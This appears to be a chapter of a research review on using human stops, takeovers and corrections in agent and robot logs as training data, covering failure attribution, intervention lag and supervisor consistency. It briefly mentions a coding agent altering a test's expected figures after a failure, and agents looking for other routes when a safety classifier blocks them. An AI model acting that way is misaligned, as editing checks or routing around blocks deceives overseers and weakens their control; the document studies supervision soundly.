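Lack of access is becoming a less common reason for users to take over. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the cloud browser's secure form to August 25, 2026, and reports that the browser previously could not sign in to websites. Since December 2, OpenAI's dots, assistants that keep working between chats, have been able to sign in with saved passwords once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Users can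 therefore give approval instead of performing some of the steps themselves. Takeovers could become less frequent even if the policy does not improve, and those that remain would more often mean that the agent was stuck.

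## How well an intervention locates the start of an error

Even when a stop means that the agent went wrong, the log records the time of the stop, not the time of the error. The gap between them depends on what delayed the intervention.

### What delays an intervention

An intervention lag includes the time it takes for the error to become visible, for the person to notice it, and for the person to act. In the coding example, the false assumption at step 12 had no visible effect until the test at step 18 put some sales in the wrong month. Unless the user was reading the code, there was nothing to notice for the first six of the nine steps of lag. The other three steps cover noticing and acting, but we can't tell from the log how long each took. The user may have spotted the wrong month at once and waited to see whether the agent would fix it, or may have looked back at the screen only at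 step 21.

When a robot slips, the error usually becomes visible almost immediately, as when a gripper closes next to a nut instead of around it. The delay before an intervention is then mostly the reaction time of someone who is already watching. The operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds. Waymo's test drivers took 0.9 seconds, but they were responding to an alert and did not have to notice the problem themselves.

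Software agents' errors can stay hidden for much longer. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this delay for agents that operate a desktop computer. They chained short tasks into long ones across several applications and ran a scripted solution to record the correct value at each stage. They then compared 619 failed runs by six agents with these records and looked for each run's root cause, which they define as the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which the task could still have succeeded. Human annotators checked the results.

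The median delay between the root cause and the first explicit evidence was 17 steps, and 78 percent of the errors took at least three steps to show. Evidence appeared in 602 of the runs, but in 60 percent of those it appeared only at the final step. In one run, an agent that was supposed to repeat a user's usual restaurant order failed to open the order history at step 3 and continued anyway. The mistake became explicit at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished.

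Planning and perception errors, such as taking records from the wrong year, accounted for 57 percent of the root causes. Only 19 percent were execution errors, such as a misplaced click, which the next screenshot tends to reveal. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors make up 84 and 71 percent of the errors in two older collections of computer and phone use, so a trainer relying on those collections would expect far shorter delays.

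Nobody was supervising these runs, and a person might have caught some of the errors sooner. Users know what they usually order, so they could recognise the wrong salad in the basket before anything in the log contradicted it. But the 17 steps don't include the time a person would need to notice an error and act.

Someone can also notice an error without finding its source. Hu and colleagues had each agent resume its own failed runs at various points after the root cause, without warning it that anything was wrong. At every point, each agent recognised the problem in at most 44 percent of cases. When GPT-5.5 resumed 25 steps after the root cause instead of 20, it noticed the problem more often (21 percent of cases versus 16) but completed fewer tasks (19 percent versus 25.5). The researchers suggest that the damage had become easier to see, but the screenshot showing its cause was no longer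 among the 20 the agent could consult. This is only suggestive, because the changes are small and the two points involve partly different runs. But a user who returns to a long run and finds the result wrong is in much the same position, able to see the damage but not necessarily its cause.

### Working back from the stop

A simple model shows how much the timing of a stop can reveal. Suppose that each step of a run that has gone well so far has a probability p of starting an error. From that step on, the person has a probability h of catching the error at each step, and stops the agent on catching it. If the stop comes at step T, the probability that the error began k steps earlier is proportional to:

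(1 − p)^(T − k − 1) × p × (1 − h)^k × h

The first factor is the chance that every step before the error was sound, and (1 − h)^k is the chance that the person missed the error k times. Moving the supposed start of the error one step earlier requires one more miss and one fewer sound step, so it multiplies the probability by:

(1 − h) / (1 − p)

The table uses a p of 0.02, or one error per 50 steps on average, and compares an attentive supervisor with an inattentive one. The last three rows apply the model to the coding example, where the stop comes at step 21 and the error can't have begun before step 1.

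| | Attentive (h = 0.25) | Inattentive (h = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for each earlier step | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Mean lag in a long run | About 3 steps | About 32 steps |
| Steps that hold 90% of the probability in a long run | 9 | 75 |
| Chance that the error began at step 21 | 24% | 6.4% |
| Chance that it began at step 12 | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Chance that it began at step 1 | 0.1% | 3.4% |

With the attentive supervisor, a trainer could reasonably examine the last nine steps, 13 to 21, and would miss the false assumption, at step 12, by one step. With the inattentive supervisor, the 75 steps exceed the length of the run. Even after allowing for the short run, the trainer would need 19 of the 21 steps to reach 90 percent. Step 12 gets 4.8 percent of the blame, the same share as if the trainer ignored the timing and spread the blame evenly over all 21 steps.

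If a supervisor catches errors at the same rate as they arise (h = p), the factor is 1, and the timing of the intervention gives no reason to prefer one earlier step to another. With the attentive supervisor, the model predicts that a window as wide as 15 steps would contain the start of the error 98 percent of the time, but that on average about 11 of those steps would be sound actions from before the error.

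The figures for long runs assume that the run began well before the stop, and all the figures assume that the person never stops a run that has no error. The second assumption is clearly false for coding agents. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that at least 12 percent of stops follow no error. At 12 percent, the nine-step window contains the start of an error in about 80 percent of cases instead of 90.

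It is also doubtful that p is constant. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, found that the decisive errors in two hand-designed systems were concentrated in the early steps, where the agents plan the task and divide the work. If each of the first five steps of the coding run were five times as likely to start an error as each later step, the probability that the error started in those five steps would rise from 18 to 59 percent with the inattentive supervisor, even though they are the furthest from the stop.

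The most damaging assumption is probably that h is constant. It implies that the error most likely began at the last step before the stop, which is reasonable for a slip that anyone can see. For a hidden error, h is near zero until the effects appear and much higher afterwards, so the steps just before the stop may contain only the error's consequences. By Hu and colleagues' figures, even if a person had stopped each run as soon as the evidence appeared, a window of three steps would have contained the root cause of only 22 percent of the errors that surfaced, and a window of 15 steps would have contained the root cause of fewer than half.

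### Windows and hand-labelled errors

Robot researchers have still mostly used a fixed window of steps before the takeover. In *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018) trained a small remote-controlled car to drive among pedestrians on a campus. Their method, Learn-from-Intervention DAgger, keeps the last L situations and actions in a queue and saves the queue when the expert takes over. They include these earlier steps because the expert needs time to react, and because more than one earlier step probably contributed to the mistake.

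The method then alters the saved actions by measuring the difference between the car's action and the expert's at the takeover and spreading this error back over the queue with a "backtrack function". Bi and colleagues tried logarithmic, exponential and linear functions, and the linear one worked best. For example, if the correction shrinks evenly to zero over a ten-step queue, a steering error of 20 degrees at the takeover becomes a correction of 10 degrees five steps earlier.

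This gives the car a better action to copy at each earlier step, without anyone having to decide where the error began. The car succeeded more often after successive rounds of training, though partly because each round added data. The idea relies on actions being numbers, such as a steering angle that can be halved. It doesn't apply to a choice between assuming that a database uses UTC and checking whether it does, because there is no action halfway between the two.

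Sirius gives the 15 robot actions before each takeover a weight of zero. Liu and colleagues tested this choice on data from the first round of their two simulated tasks, and the policy did worse when they treated those steps as ordinary robot actions. It also did worse when they removed the extra weight on human interventions or the protected share for the original demonstrations.

The best window length depends on how fast the operator reacts. An operator who took four seconds instead of two would need a window of about 30 actions, and no single length would suit data combined from both operators. A window based on reaction time also covers only the time the operator takes to notice a problem and act. That works for Sirius because an operator can see when a robot arm is about to drop a gear. RLIF avoids choosing a length by passing its penalty back through many similar runs, which a trainer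 may not have.

A more exact but much more laborious method is to find the start of every error by hand. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,500 failed episodes of a simulated furniture-assembly task in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They mainly studied how many planned actions a robot should carry out before it takes a new observation, but one of their tests needed corrected runs. In each failed episode, a single annotator marked the moment when the robot first strayed from a normal course in a way that eventually made it fail. The researchers reset the simulator to that moment, had a scripted expert finish the task from there, and trained the policy on the corrected runs.

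The correction in these runs starts where the annotator marked the error, so its timing needs no adjustment for reaction time. The method requires a simulator that can return to any moment and someone to review 1,500 failures. Zeng and colleagues used one annotator to keep the labels consistent, so it is unknown how often a second person would have chosen a different moment.

Some failures may not have a definite starting point. The corrections mostly fixed basic problems, such as a table leg that missed its socket. They did not fix policies that kept lining up the gripper with the leg and never picked it up. Each of those movements was reasonable, and the expert had made them too, but the policies repeated them until time ran out. An annotator can mark a moment by which the robot should have moved on, but whether to mark the third attempt or the fifth is partly a matter of taste.

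### Stopping the robot before the error

Trainers can also try to shorten the lag. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PHIL, a system that shows operators what a robot arm is about to do. The operator wears a headset that draws the planned path of the gripper's two fingertips in the real workspace. The policy plans 30 actions at a time, or one and a half seconds of movement, and replans every half second. If the path leads somewhere wrong, the operator squeezes a trigger to take over before the arm gets there.

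The policy goes on planning during the takeover, and the headset goes on displaying the plans, but the arm follows the operator. Jiang and colleagues pair each of these unused plans with the next 30 actions that the arm really made from the same position, and train the policy to prefer the real ones. They leave out the last plan displayed before the operator lets go of the trigger, because handing back control at that point implies that the operator found the plan acceptable. For each pair, the loss is:

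−log σ(β × (imitation loss on the rejected plan − imitation loss on the actions taken))

Here σ and β have the same roles as in PPL, the driving method that displayed a predicted path in simulation. The loss falls as the policy fits the actions taken better than it fits the rejected plan. The policy also continues to imitate the original demonstrations.

Jiang and colleagues collected five correction runs with the headset and five without it for each of four tasks, to separate the effect of the preview from that of the preference training. They trained on each set twice, once with preferences and once by only imitating the corrections, as in HG-DAgger. They also tried a mixture of two runs with the preview and three without. The table shows the success rate over 25 trials per condition.

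| Task | Imitation, no preview | Imitation, preview | Imitation, mixed | Preferences, no preview | Preferences, preview | Preferences, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a banana | 56 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 56 | 16 |
| Folding a towel | 48 | 40 | 52 | 36 | 68 | 20 |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24 | 28 | 36 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20 | 36 | 60 | 16 | 40 | 12 |
| Average | 37 | 40 | 52 | 31 | 54 | 12 |

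Under preference training, the preview raised the success rate on all four tasks. Under imitation, it helped on two and made no difference on one, and the success rate was slightly lower with it on the towel. Individual comparisons are imprecise with so few trials. The gain on the banana is two trials. The gain on the towel, where success rose from 36 to 68 percent, has a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 58 percentage points. The average gain of 23 points under preference training is more convincing, but the result for each condition still comes from a single set of five correction runs, and another five might have given different results.

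Preference learning benefits more than imitation from a preview, probably because of where the rejected plan starts. When an operator takes over late, the rejected plan and the correction both start from an already bad position, so the robot learns from the comparison how to get out of it. With a preview, both start before the mistake, where the right and wrong courses separate. Imitation never uses the rejected plan, so it gains less from having that plan start in the right place.

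The corrections affected what the robots learned under imitation, even where success rates hardly changed. Robots that had mostly seen people recover from errors apparently learned to make recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues counted these unneeded movements across 120 successful runs. Policies that had imitated late corrections made 214, compared with 21 for policies that had imitated corrections made with the preview.

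The mixed data gave the best results of all under imitation but very poor ones under preference training, where success averaged 12 percent and the robot never got the carrot into the pot. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one possibility is that the preference pairs contradict each other. In similar-looking positions, the late corrections may favour pulling back while the early ones favour going ahead. A policy trained by imitation can keep both options, whereas preference training makes each of them less likely in turn. The same problem could affect anyone who trains on ordinary logs, in which some people will have stepped in early and others late.

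A 1.5-second preview would not have exposed the false assumption in the coding run. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is a written plan that the user reads before the agent changes any code. If the plan for the sales report had mentioned converting from UTC, the user could have objected then.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed run

If nobody stopped the agent, a trainer can still search the log of a failed run for the step that caused the failure, a task called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave the task its usual definition, which is to find the decisive error. This is the earliest step where taking a correct action instead, and continuing correctly from there, would have made the run succeed.

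The Who&When dataset has 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure. To decide whether an agent had overlooked something on a website, they had to visit the website themselves. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and the experts disagreed about some of these before discussing them.

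Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the start. Under the guidelines in *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators mark a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still weighing several possibilities. In the coding example, one annotator might choose step 12, where the agent assumed UTC, and another might choose the first step where it wrote code using that assumption. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such labels as costly and often ambiguous, and says they may require considerable expertise in the task.

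In 2025, the best automatic method picked the labelled step in 14.2 percent of the failures. Accuracy has risen a great deal since then.

| Method | Failures tested | Exact step (%) | Within three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method of 2025 | Who&When | 14.2 | not given |
| Binary search from 2025, run with Qwen3.8-Max | Who&When | 37.5 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | Who&When, short logs | 52.4 | not given |
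| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | Who&When, long logs | 39.3 | not given |
| DeFA, run with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 52.7 | 71.7 |
| DeFA, run with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 80.3 | 95.3 |

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested direct prompting with five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models found the exact step in 43 to 52 percent of short logs, which average 9 steps, and in 25 to 39 percent of long ones, which average 29. The percentages imply that only 28 logs were long, so a single log moves the result by almost four points. Still, a drop of this size over 20 extra steps is discouraging for diagnosing runs of several hundred steps.

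*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gets the best results on the full dataset by first having a language model link each step to the earlier steps whose results it uses. The model then flags steps that may have broken the requirements of the task, and traces where each suspect step got its information and which later steps relied on it. Finally, it judges which suspect step would have saved the run if the agent had done it correctly. In one failure, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. DeFA chose step 16, as the human annotators had.

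Most of DeFA's advantage is in choosing between neighbouring steps. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model the whole log and asked it to find the error, it identified the exact step only 18 percent of the time but came within three steps 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for DeFA. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this simple prompt did better than DeFA on the looser measure. Coming within three steps is easy in a nine-step log, where that range can cover seven steps. A trainer who plans to discard a window of steps might do nearly as well with the simple prompt, but one who wants to rewrite a single decision needs the exact step.

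The 80 percent on Who&When Pro is harder to interpret because the dataset's failures come from known errors inserted into runs. This makes the labels reliable but probably also makes the errors easier to spot. The simple prompt that found 18 percent of the natural errors found 70 percent of the inserted ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the dataset's single-agent runs because scores on them are close to the maximum. The 53 percent is a better guide to performance on errors that agents make by themselves.

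Models' internal activations may also contain more information about the faulty step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small open models as the models read each log. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the exact step in 48 percent of the short logs, while the best of three prompts found it in 14 percent. The classifiers were trained on labelled logs from the same dataset, so they may have learned where its errors tend to occur as well as what an error looks like.

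Some errors are easier to trace than others. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that in one system, attribution was correct for 53 percent of failures caused by data-processing agents and 22 percent of those caused by web-using agents. A crashed script leaves an error message, whereas a vague search result can look normal in the log.

An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's findings to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The agent's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis.

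### What the stop adds

A human stop narrows this search. If the person stopped the agent because of an error, the error began at or before the stop. In the coding example, this rules out steps 22 to 40 and leaves 21 candidates. The successful finish also shows that the damage was still repairable at step 21, and the user's edits show what needed repair. For a run that failed without supervision, the trainer would have to imagine a correct alternative and guess whether it would have worked.

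The person's words can narrow the search much further. Suppose that only steps 12, 14 and 17 of the coding run involved times. The user's note that the shop stores local time then reduces the 21 candidates to three. With the inattentive supervisor from the earlier model, the probability of step 12 rises from 4.8 to 31 percent. Step 17 is still slightly more likely because it is closest to the stop, but tracing the dependencies, as DeFA does, shows that steps 14 and 17 rely on the assumption made at step 12.

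OLAF, which trains robots on verbal corrections, uses the reason for a stop to decide what the robot should have done, but not when it should have done it. It applies one replacement action to the whole window before the stop. Liu and colleagues found that asking the language model about each step separately gave similar results and took about 15 times as many calls. Using one action makes sense when the window lasts a second or two and the robot should have been moving left throughout, but it would make no sense for steps 7 to 21 of the coding run.

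Users often report a symptom instead of a cause. If the user had written only that some sales were in the wrong month, the trainer would know which output to start from but would still have to trace the error back through the time conversion to the assumption about UTC.

The user may also have stopped the agent over a different error from the one the trainer wants to find. After the test at step 18 gave the wrong month, the agent made a second and arguably worse mistake by starting to change the figures that the test expected. A user who stopped the agent for this reason reacted within two or three steps, and may not have known about the false assumption until they looked into why the test had failed. If the log records only the stop, a trainer who penalises steps 19 to 21 would address the second mistake but not the false assumption that came first.

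## Whether people intervene consistently enough

A trainer usually has logs from both attentive and inattentive supervisors, who leave different evidence about the same error. Whether the trainer can combine these logs depends on how consistent people are. The same person may react differently from one day to the next, and two people may stop the same run at different points, or stop it at the same point but want different corrections. The available studies suggest that people have fairly steady supervision habits, but that the exact step at which they intervene is hard to predict and that their corrections are often no better than what the agent was about to do.

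### One person over time

In SWE-chat, a user's style is consistent across about three quarters of sessions. Over longer periods, people change how they supervise. Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed, and found that those with around 10 interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. But experienced users checked less in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

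Anthropic thinks new users have little reason to interrupt because they vet each action beforehand, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product's default at the time pushed new users towards approving every action. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who had completed 750 sessions by February 2026 was a very heavy user, and may have supervised differently from the start.

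The agent changes as well. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A trainer therefore can't tell from a change in how often someone intervenes whether the person, the agent or the work has changed.

Attention can also fade within a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts and warned of "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent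 after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one such command, so the decline is a difference between testers who saw it early and testers who saw it late. The testers were also not working on their own code and had less to lose than a real user. Even so, an approval rate this high for dangerous commands makes approvals nearly useless as labels. Suppose 1 in 100 commands is dangerous, and users approve 97 percent of the safe ones and 86.4 percent of the dangerous ones. Then 0.9 percent of approved commands would be dangerous, compared with 1 percent of all commands.

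Users are much more selective about plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some may have changed their minds on seeing the plan, but they evidently read it. A trainer would therefore have good reason to give an approved plan more weight than an approved command.

### How product settings change the meaning of silence

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans.

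In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit project files without any check. A second model, the classifier, decides whether the agent may take riskier actions, such as running most shell commands. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way. The system goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

| Setting | Editing a project file | Running a shell command | What a lack of objection tells a trainer |
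|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | User must approve | User must approve | The user clicked "approve", perhaps without reading |
| Manual approval, with a standing rule for the command | User must approve | Goes ahead | The user once allowed commands of this type |
| Auto mode | Goes ahead | Classifier usually decides | The classifier saw no danger in the command; the user may not have been watching |
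| Permissions bypassed | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Nothing, unless the user was watching |

None of these settings is rare. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

In the coding example, the false assumption was made at step 12, and nobody objected until step 21. With manual approval, the user would have had to approve each edit in between, so the log would contain explicit approvals of code based on the false assumption. In auto mode, the same user could watch the same run without responding to those edits. If the trainer counted approvals as stronger evidence than silence, the policy would learn the false assumption more firmly from manual approval, which was supposed to be the more careful setting.

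The classifier would not have helped either, because it checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and a wrong assumption about time zones is none of these. Its blocks come from a model, so a trainer who wants human judgement has to separate them from refusals by the user. Recording the permission setting with every step would also help, because otherwise users may seem to have changed after August 14 when only the default did.

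### Different people on the same tasks

CowCorpus, a dataset that Guo and colleagues collected from 20 users of a web agent, allows a partly controlled comparison between people because ten of each user's 20 tasks were the same for everyone. One shared task was to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. Users chose the other ten tasks themselves. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over. An average run had 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps on the shared tasks, compared with 6.1 and 0.9 on the tasks users chose.

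Guo and colleagues calculated four numbers for each user: interventions per action, the ratio of human steps to agent steps, how far into the run the human steps came, and the share of interventions after which the agent acted again (the handback rate). A clustering algorithm then sorted the users into four groups.

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | Whether the user hands control back |
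|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Usually not |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Hardly ever | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Nearly always |

The researchers chose the number of groups, and splitting 20 people into four groups leaves an average of only five in each. The styles are a useful description of these users, but another 20 might divide differently. Runs of the same task also differed because the agent worked on live websites. Users could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. CowCorpus therefore shows that some people step in much more than others, but not whether two people would have stopped the same run at the same step.

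Guo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could predict when the user would intervene, given the run so far, the current page and the agent's proposed action. They left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict. Users intervened at about 37 of the 251 steps in the test set.

Guo and colleagues' best fine-tuned model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, predicted 85.3 percent of steps correctly. Always predicting no intervention would give the same accuracy, because 214 of the 251 steps had none. They report that fine-tuning improved accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percent, but these are percentage-point gains over models that, before fine-tuning, did far worse than always predicting no intervention.

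The F1 score is more informative here because it ignores the steps where the model correctly predicts silence. It combines precision, the share of predicted interventions that really happened, with recall, the share of real interventions that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The published rates imply that Gemma predicted 16 interventions and was right about 8 of them, a precision of 50 percent. It missed 29 of the 37 actual interventions, so its recall was 22 percent and its F1 score was 0.30. Always predicting an intervention would score 0.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not fine-tuned but was given two examples and time to reason, scored 0.32. It found 21 of the 37 interventions and raised 74 false alarms.

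The test set has too few interventions for these differences to mean much. The 95 percent interval for Gemma's recall runs from about 11 to 37 percent. Users may also have intervened consistently but been hard to predict because their reasons were missing from the log. Some participants had not mentioned a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choosing something else.

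Robot supervisors are somewhat more predictable. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for about 2,000 runs in all. They also trained a strong reference policy for each task, whose value function V estimates how close the robot is to success. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. What differed was its progress over the preceding k steps:

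progress = V(current situation) − V(situation k steps earlier)

All eight people tended to step in when progress had stalled or reversed. This goes against RLIF's assumption that people react to how bad the current action is, and against Korkmaz and Bıyık's model in MILE, which also depends only on the current situation. A rule based on progress, with the same settings for every person and task, found 61 percent of the interventions in held-out data with 17.5 percent precision, about twice that of random guessing. The people's shared reason for stepping in pointed to a stretch of the run, not to a particular step.

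How much people intervene also depends on how good the robot has become. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) retrained robots on corrections over four rounds, and the time people spent in control during each run fell by an average of 72 percent across eight tasks. In their user study, the share of intervention also fell among operators with varied experience controlling robots remotely.

Among coding users, intervention data varies with expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate users' expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical novice prompt led to about five agent actions and a typical expert prompt to about 12, so an expert's next message could refer to more steps. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 percent of the time and everyone else 5 to 7 percent, so novices' logs more often end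 without a correction. The ratings took into account whether the user tended to correct the agent, so they can't independently show that experts correct it more.

### A careful user and a hands-off user

Such differences change the meaning of silence much more than the meaning of an intervention. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 steps, of which 200 are faulty. A careful user steps in at 80 percent of the faulty steps and, mistakenly, at 5 percent of the sound ones. A hands-off user steps in at 10 percent of the faulty steps and 1 percent of the sound ones. For simplicity, both react immediately. The table shows the log each user would produce.

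| | Careful user | Hands-off user |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions at faulty steps | 160 | 20 |
| Interventions at sound steps | 40 | 8 |
| Share of interventions that are right | 80% | 71% |
| Silent steps | 800 | 972 |
| Faulty steps among the silent ones | 40 | 180 |
| Share of silent steps that hide an error | 5% | 18.5% |

The hands-off user intervenes far less often than the careful user, but those interventions are nearly as reliable. This user's silence is very weak evidence that a step was correct. If 20 percent of all steps are faulty, 18.5 percent of the steps this user doesn't object to are still faulty.

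HG-DAgger discards the agent's own steps, so a supervisor who rarely intervenes would mainly leave it with too little data. EIL treats any step the supervisor allows as good enough, so it would count 180 faulty steps in the same log as good examples.

If the trainer combined the two logs without noting whose they were, the policy would learn what to avoid almost entirely from the careful user, who made 88 percent of the interventions. It would learn what to keep mostly from the hands-off user, who accounted for 55 percent of the steps without an intervention.

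If both people watched the same run and judged each step independently, they would make the same choice at about 80 percent of steps, but mostly because neither stepped in. Cohen's kappa would be only 0.10. At least one of them would step in at about 212 steps, and both would do so at about 16 of those. Yet most of each person's interventions would be right. Low agreement can therefore mean that one supervisor misses many steps that need intervention, even if the interventions they do make are good labels.

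### Agreement on what the correction should be

A person can take over at the right time and still correct the robot poorly. Teegavarapu and colleagues used their reference policies to judge what the eight supervisors did after taking control. All eight were already familiar with controlling robots remotely. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, and 30 percent of takeovers left the robot further from success than it was at the start. After a typical correction, finishing the task would take about 3.2 times as long as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations.

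Some of these apparent mistakes may reflect different strategies. If the reference policy has learned to grasp an object from the right, a supervisor who moves the gripper to the left will seem to be making a mistake. The robots' final policies often preferred different actions from those people had shown them in the same situations, although people and policies both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think different strategies are the better explanation for this difference in actions.

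Two people's corrections can conflict even when both are correct. One programmer might fix the sales report by converting the times in the database query, and another by converting them in the code that prints the report. Either fix works on its own, but a policy that learned both could convert the times twice.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, treats corrections as suggestions. The robot learns from a reward for finishing the task, plus a small bonus for each human step. The bonus steers the robot towards what the person tried, and has less effect as interventions become rarer. A separate value function, trained without the bonus, estimates what follows each step, so the bonus doesn't also reward the mistakes that led to the takeover.

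Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 trials on a task in which two robot arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, while the same method without the bonus never completed the task. It succeeded in 7 of 10 trials at pouring coffee beans from a test tube, compared with 3 of 10. These tests are small, but Q-OIL also outperformed competing methods when four people supervised simulated robots.

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, try to improve the correction while the person is making it. Instead of giving the person full control during a takeover, BlenDAgger mixes their command with the policy's:

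action carried out = (1 − α) × human's action + α × policy's action

The value of α is close to 1 when the two actions are similar, the policy is confident and the person is pushing gently. It falls towards 0 as the person pushes harder. The system calculates a target for α from the cosine similarity S of the two actions, the policy's confidence C and the strength M of the person's input:

α = f(S) × f(C), where f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

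For example, if S and C are both 0.9 and the person pushes at a fifth of full strength, each factor is about 0.88 and α is 0.78, so the policy supplies most of the movement. At full strength, α is close to zero. The system calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, and smooths it over time so control doesn't switch abruptly.

Two of the researchers served as trained operators and collected five rounds of 15 corrected runs with each method. In scooping almonds into a bag without spilling any, the policy trained with BlenDAgger succeeded in 50 percent of 20 trials, compared with 15 percent for HG-DAgger. In putting a can in a cupboard, the rates were 70 and 40 percent. In simulation, BlenDAgger did better on two tasks but succeeded only 27 and 12 percent of the time. On a third, easy task, both methods succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

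Smith and colleagues then recruited 14 people with little or no experience of robot arms. These novices corrected both the original policy and one that had already learned from the trained operators' first round of corrections. On almond scooping, training on the novices' HG-DAgger takeovers lowered both policies' success to 0 percent, while training on their BlenDAgger corrections improved both. Across the two tasks, BlenDAgger did better than HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons, but novices' BlenDAgger corrections still improved the policies less than trained operators' did.

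A policy with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all 20 trials about 12 percent of the time, so the zeros may overstate the damage. The gap between novices and trained operators may not be entirely due to skill, since the trained operators used a virtual-reality controller and the novices used a 3D mouse.

Blending seems to help partly because the policy smooths out the human's movements. Handovers were 57 percent smoother than with HG-DAgger, and the corrections stayed closer to movements already in the training data. Fixing α at 0.5 also beat HG-DAgger in a simulated coffee-making task, so the formula for α seems to matter less than blending itself. But the fixed mix took 1.15 seconds to follow the person's command, instead of 0.20. In either version, the logged corrections no longer reflect only human judgement, because the policy supplied about half of each correction on average.

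### Making interventions more consistent

Robotics companies can train their operators and give them rules, such as the recovery rule in RaC. Training has limits, though. In the Q-OIL study, experienced supervisors lost progress in nearly a third of their takeovers. Training operators also suits software agents less well, because the agent has to learn what the user wants. A professional reviewer could notice that the coding agent was changing the figures in a test, but might not know that this shop stores local time.

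Another approach is to model each user and interpret their interventions accordingly. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) introduces MIND MELD, a system that learns whether a teacher tends to correct too much or too little, and too early or too late, then adjusts the teacher's labels. The adjusted labels were 55 percent better on tasks the system had not trained on, though this result probably comes from simulated teachers, who may be more consistent than real ones.

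Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate prediction model for each style of user except hands-off. All but the takeover model, which had only 11 interventions to learn from, worked best on their own group. The researchers then built an agent that asked for help only when the model predicted that the user would step in. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Twelve of the sixteen had never used the earlier agent. The ratings also measure satisfaction, not whether the interventions make good labels.

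A simpler model of a user might be enough for training. In the two-user example, the trainer mainly needs to know how often each user's silence hides an error. An expert could usually tell a 5 percent rate from an 18.5 percent rate by reviewing 100 randomly chosen silent steps from each user. The trainer would need to repeat this review occasionally, because users gain experience and products change their defaults.

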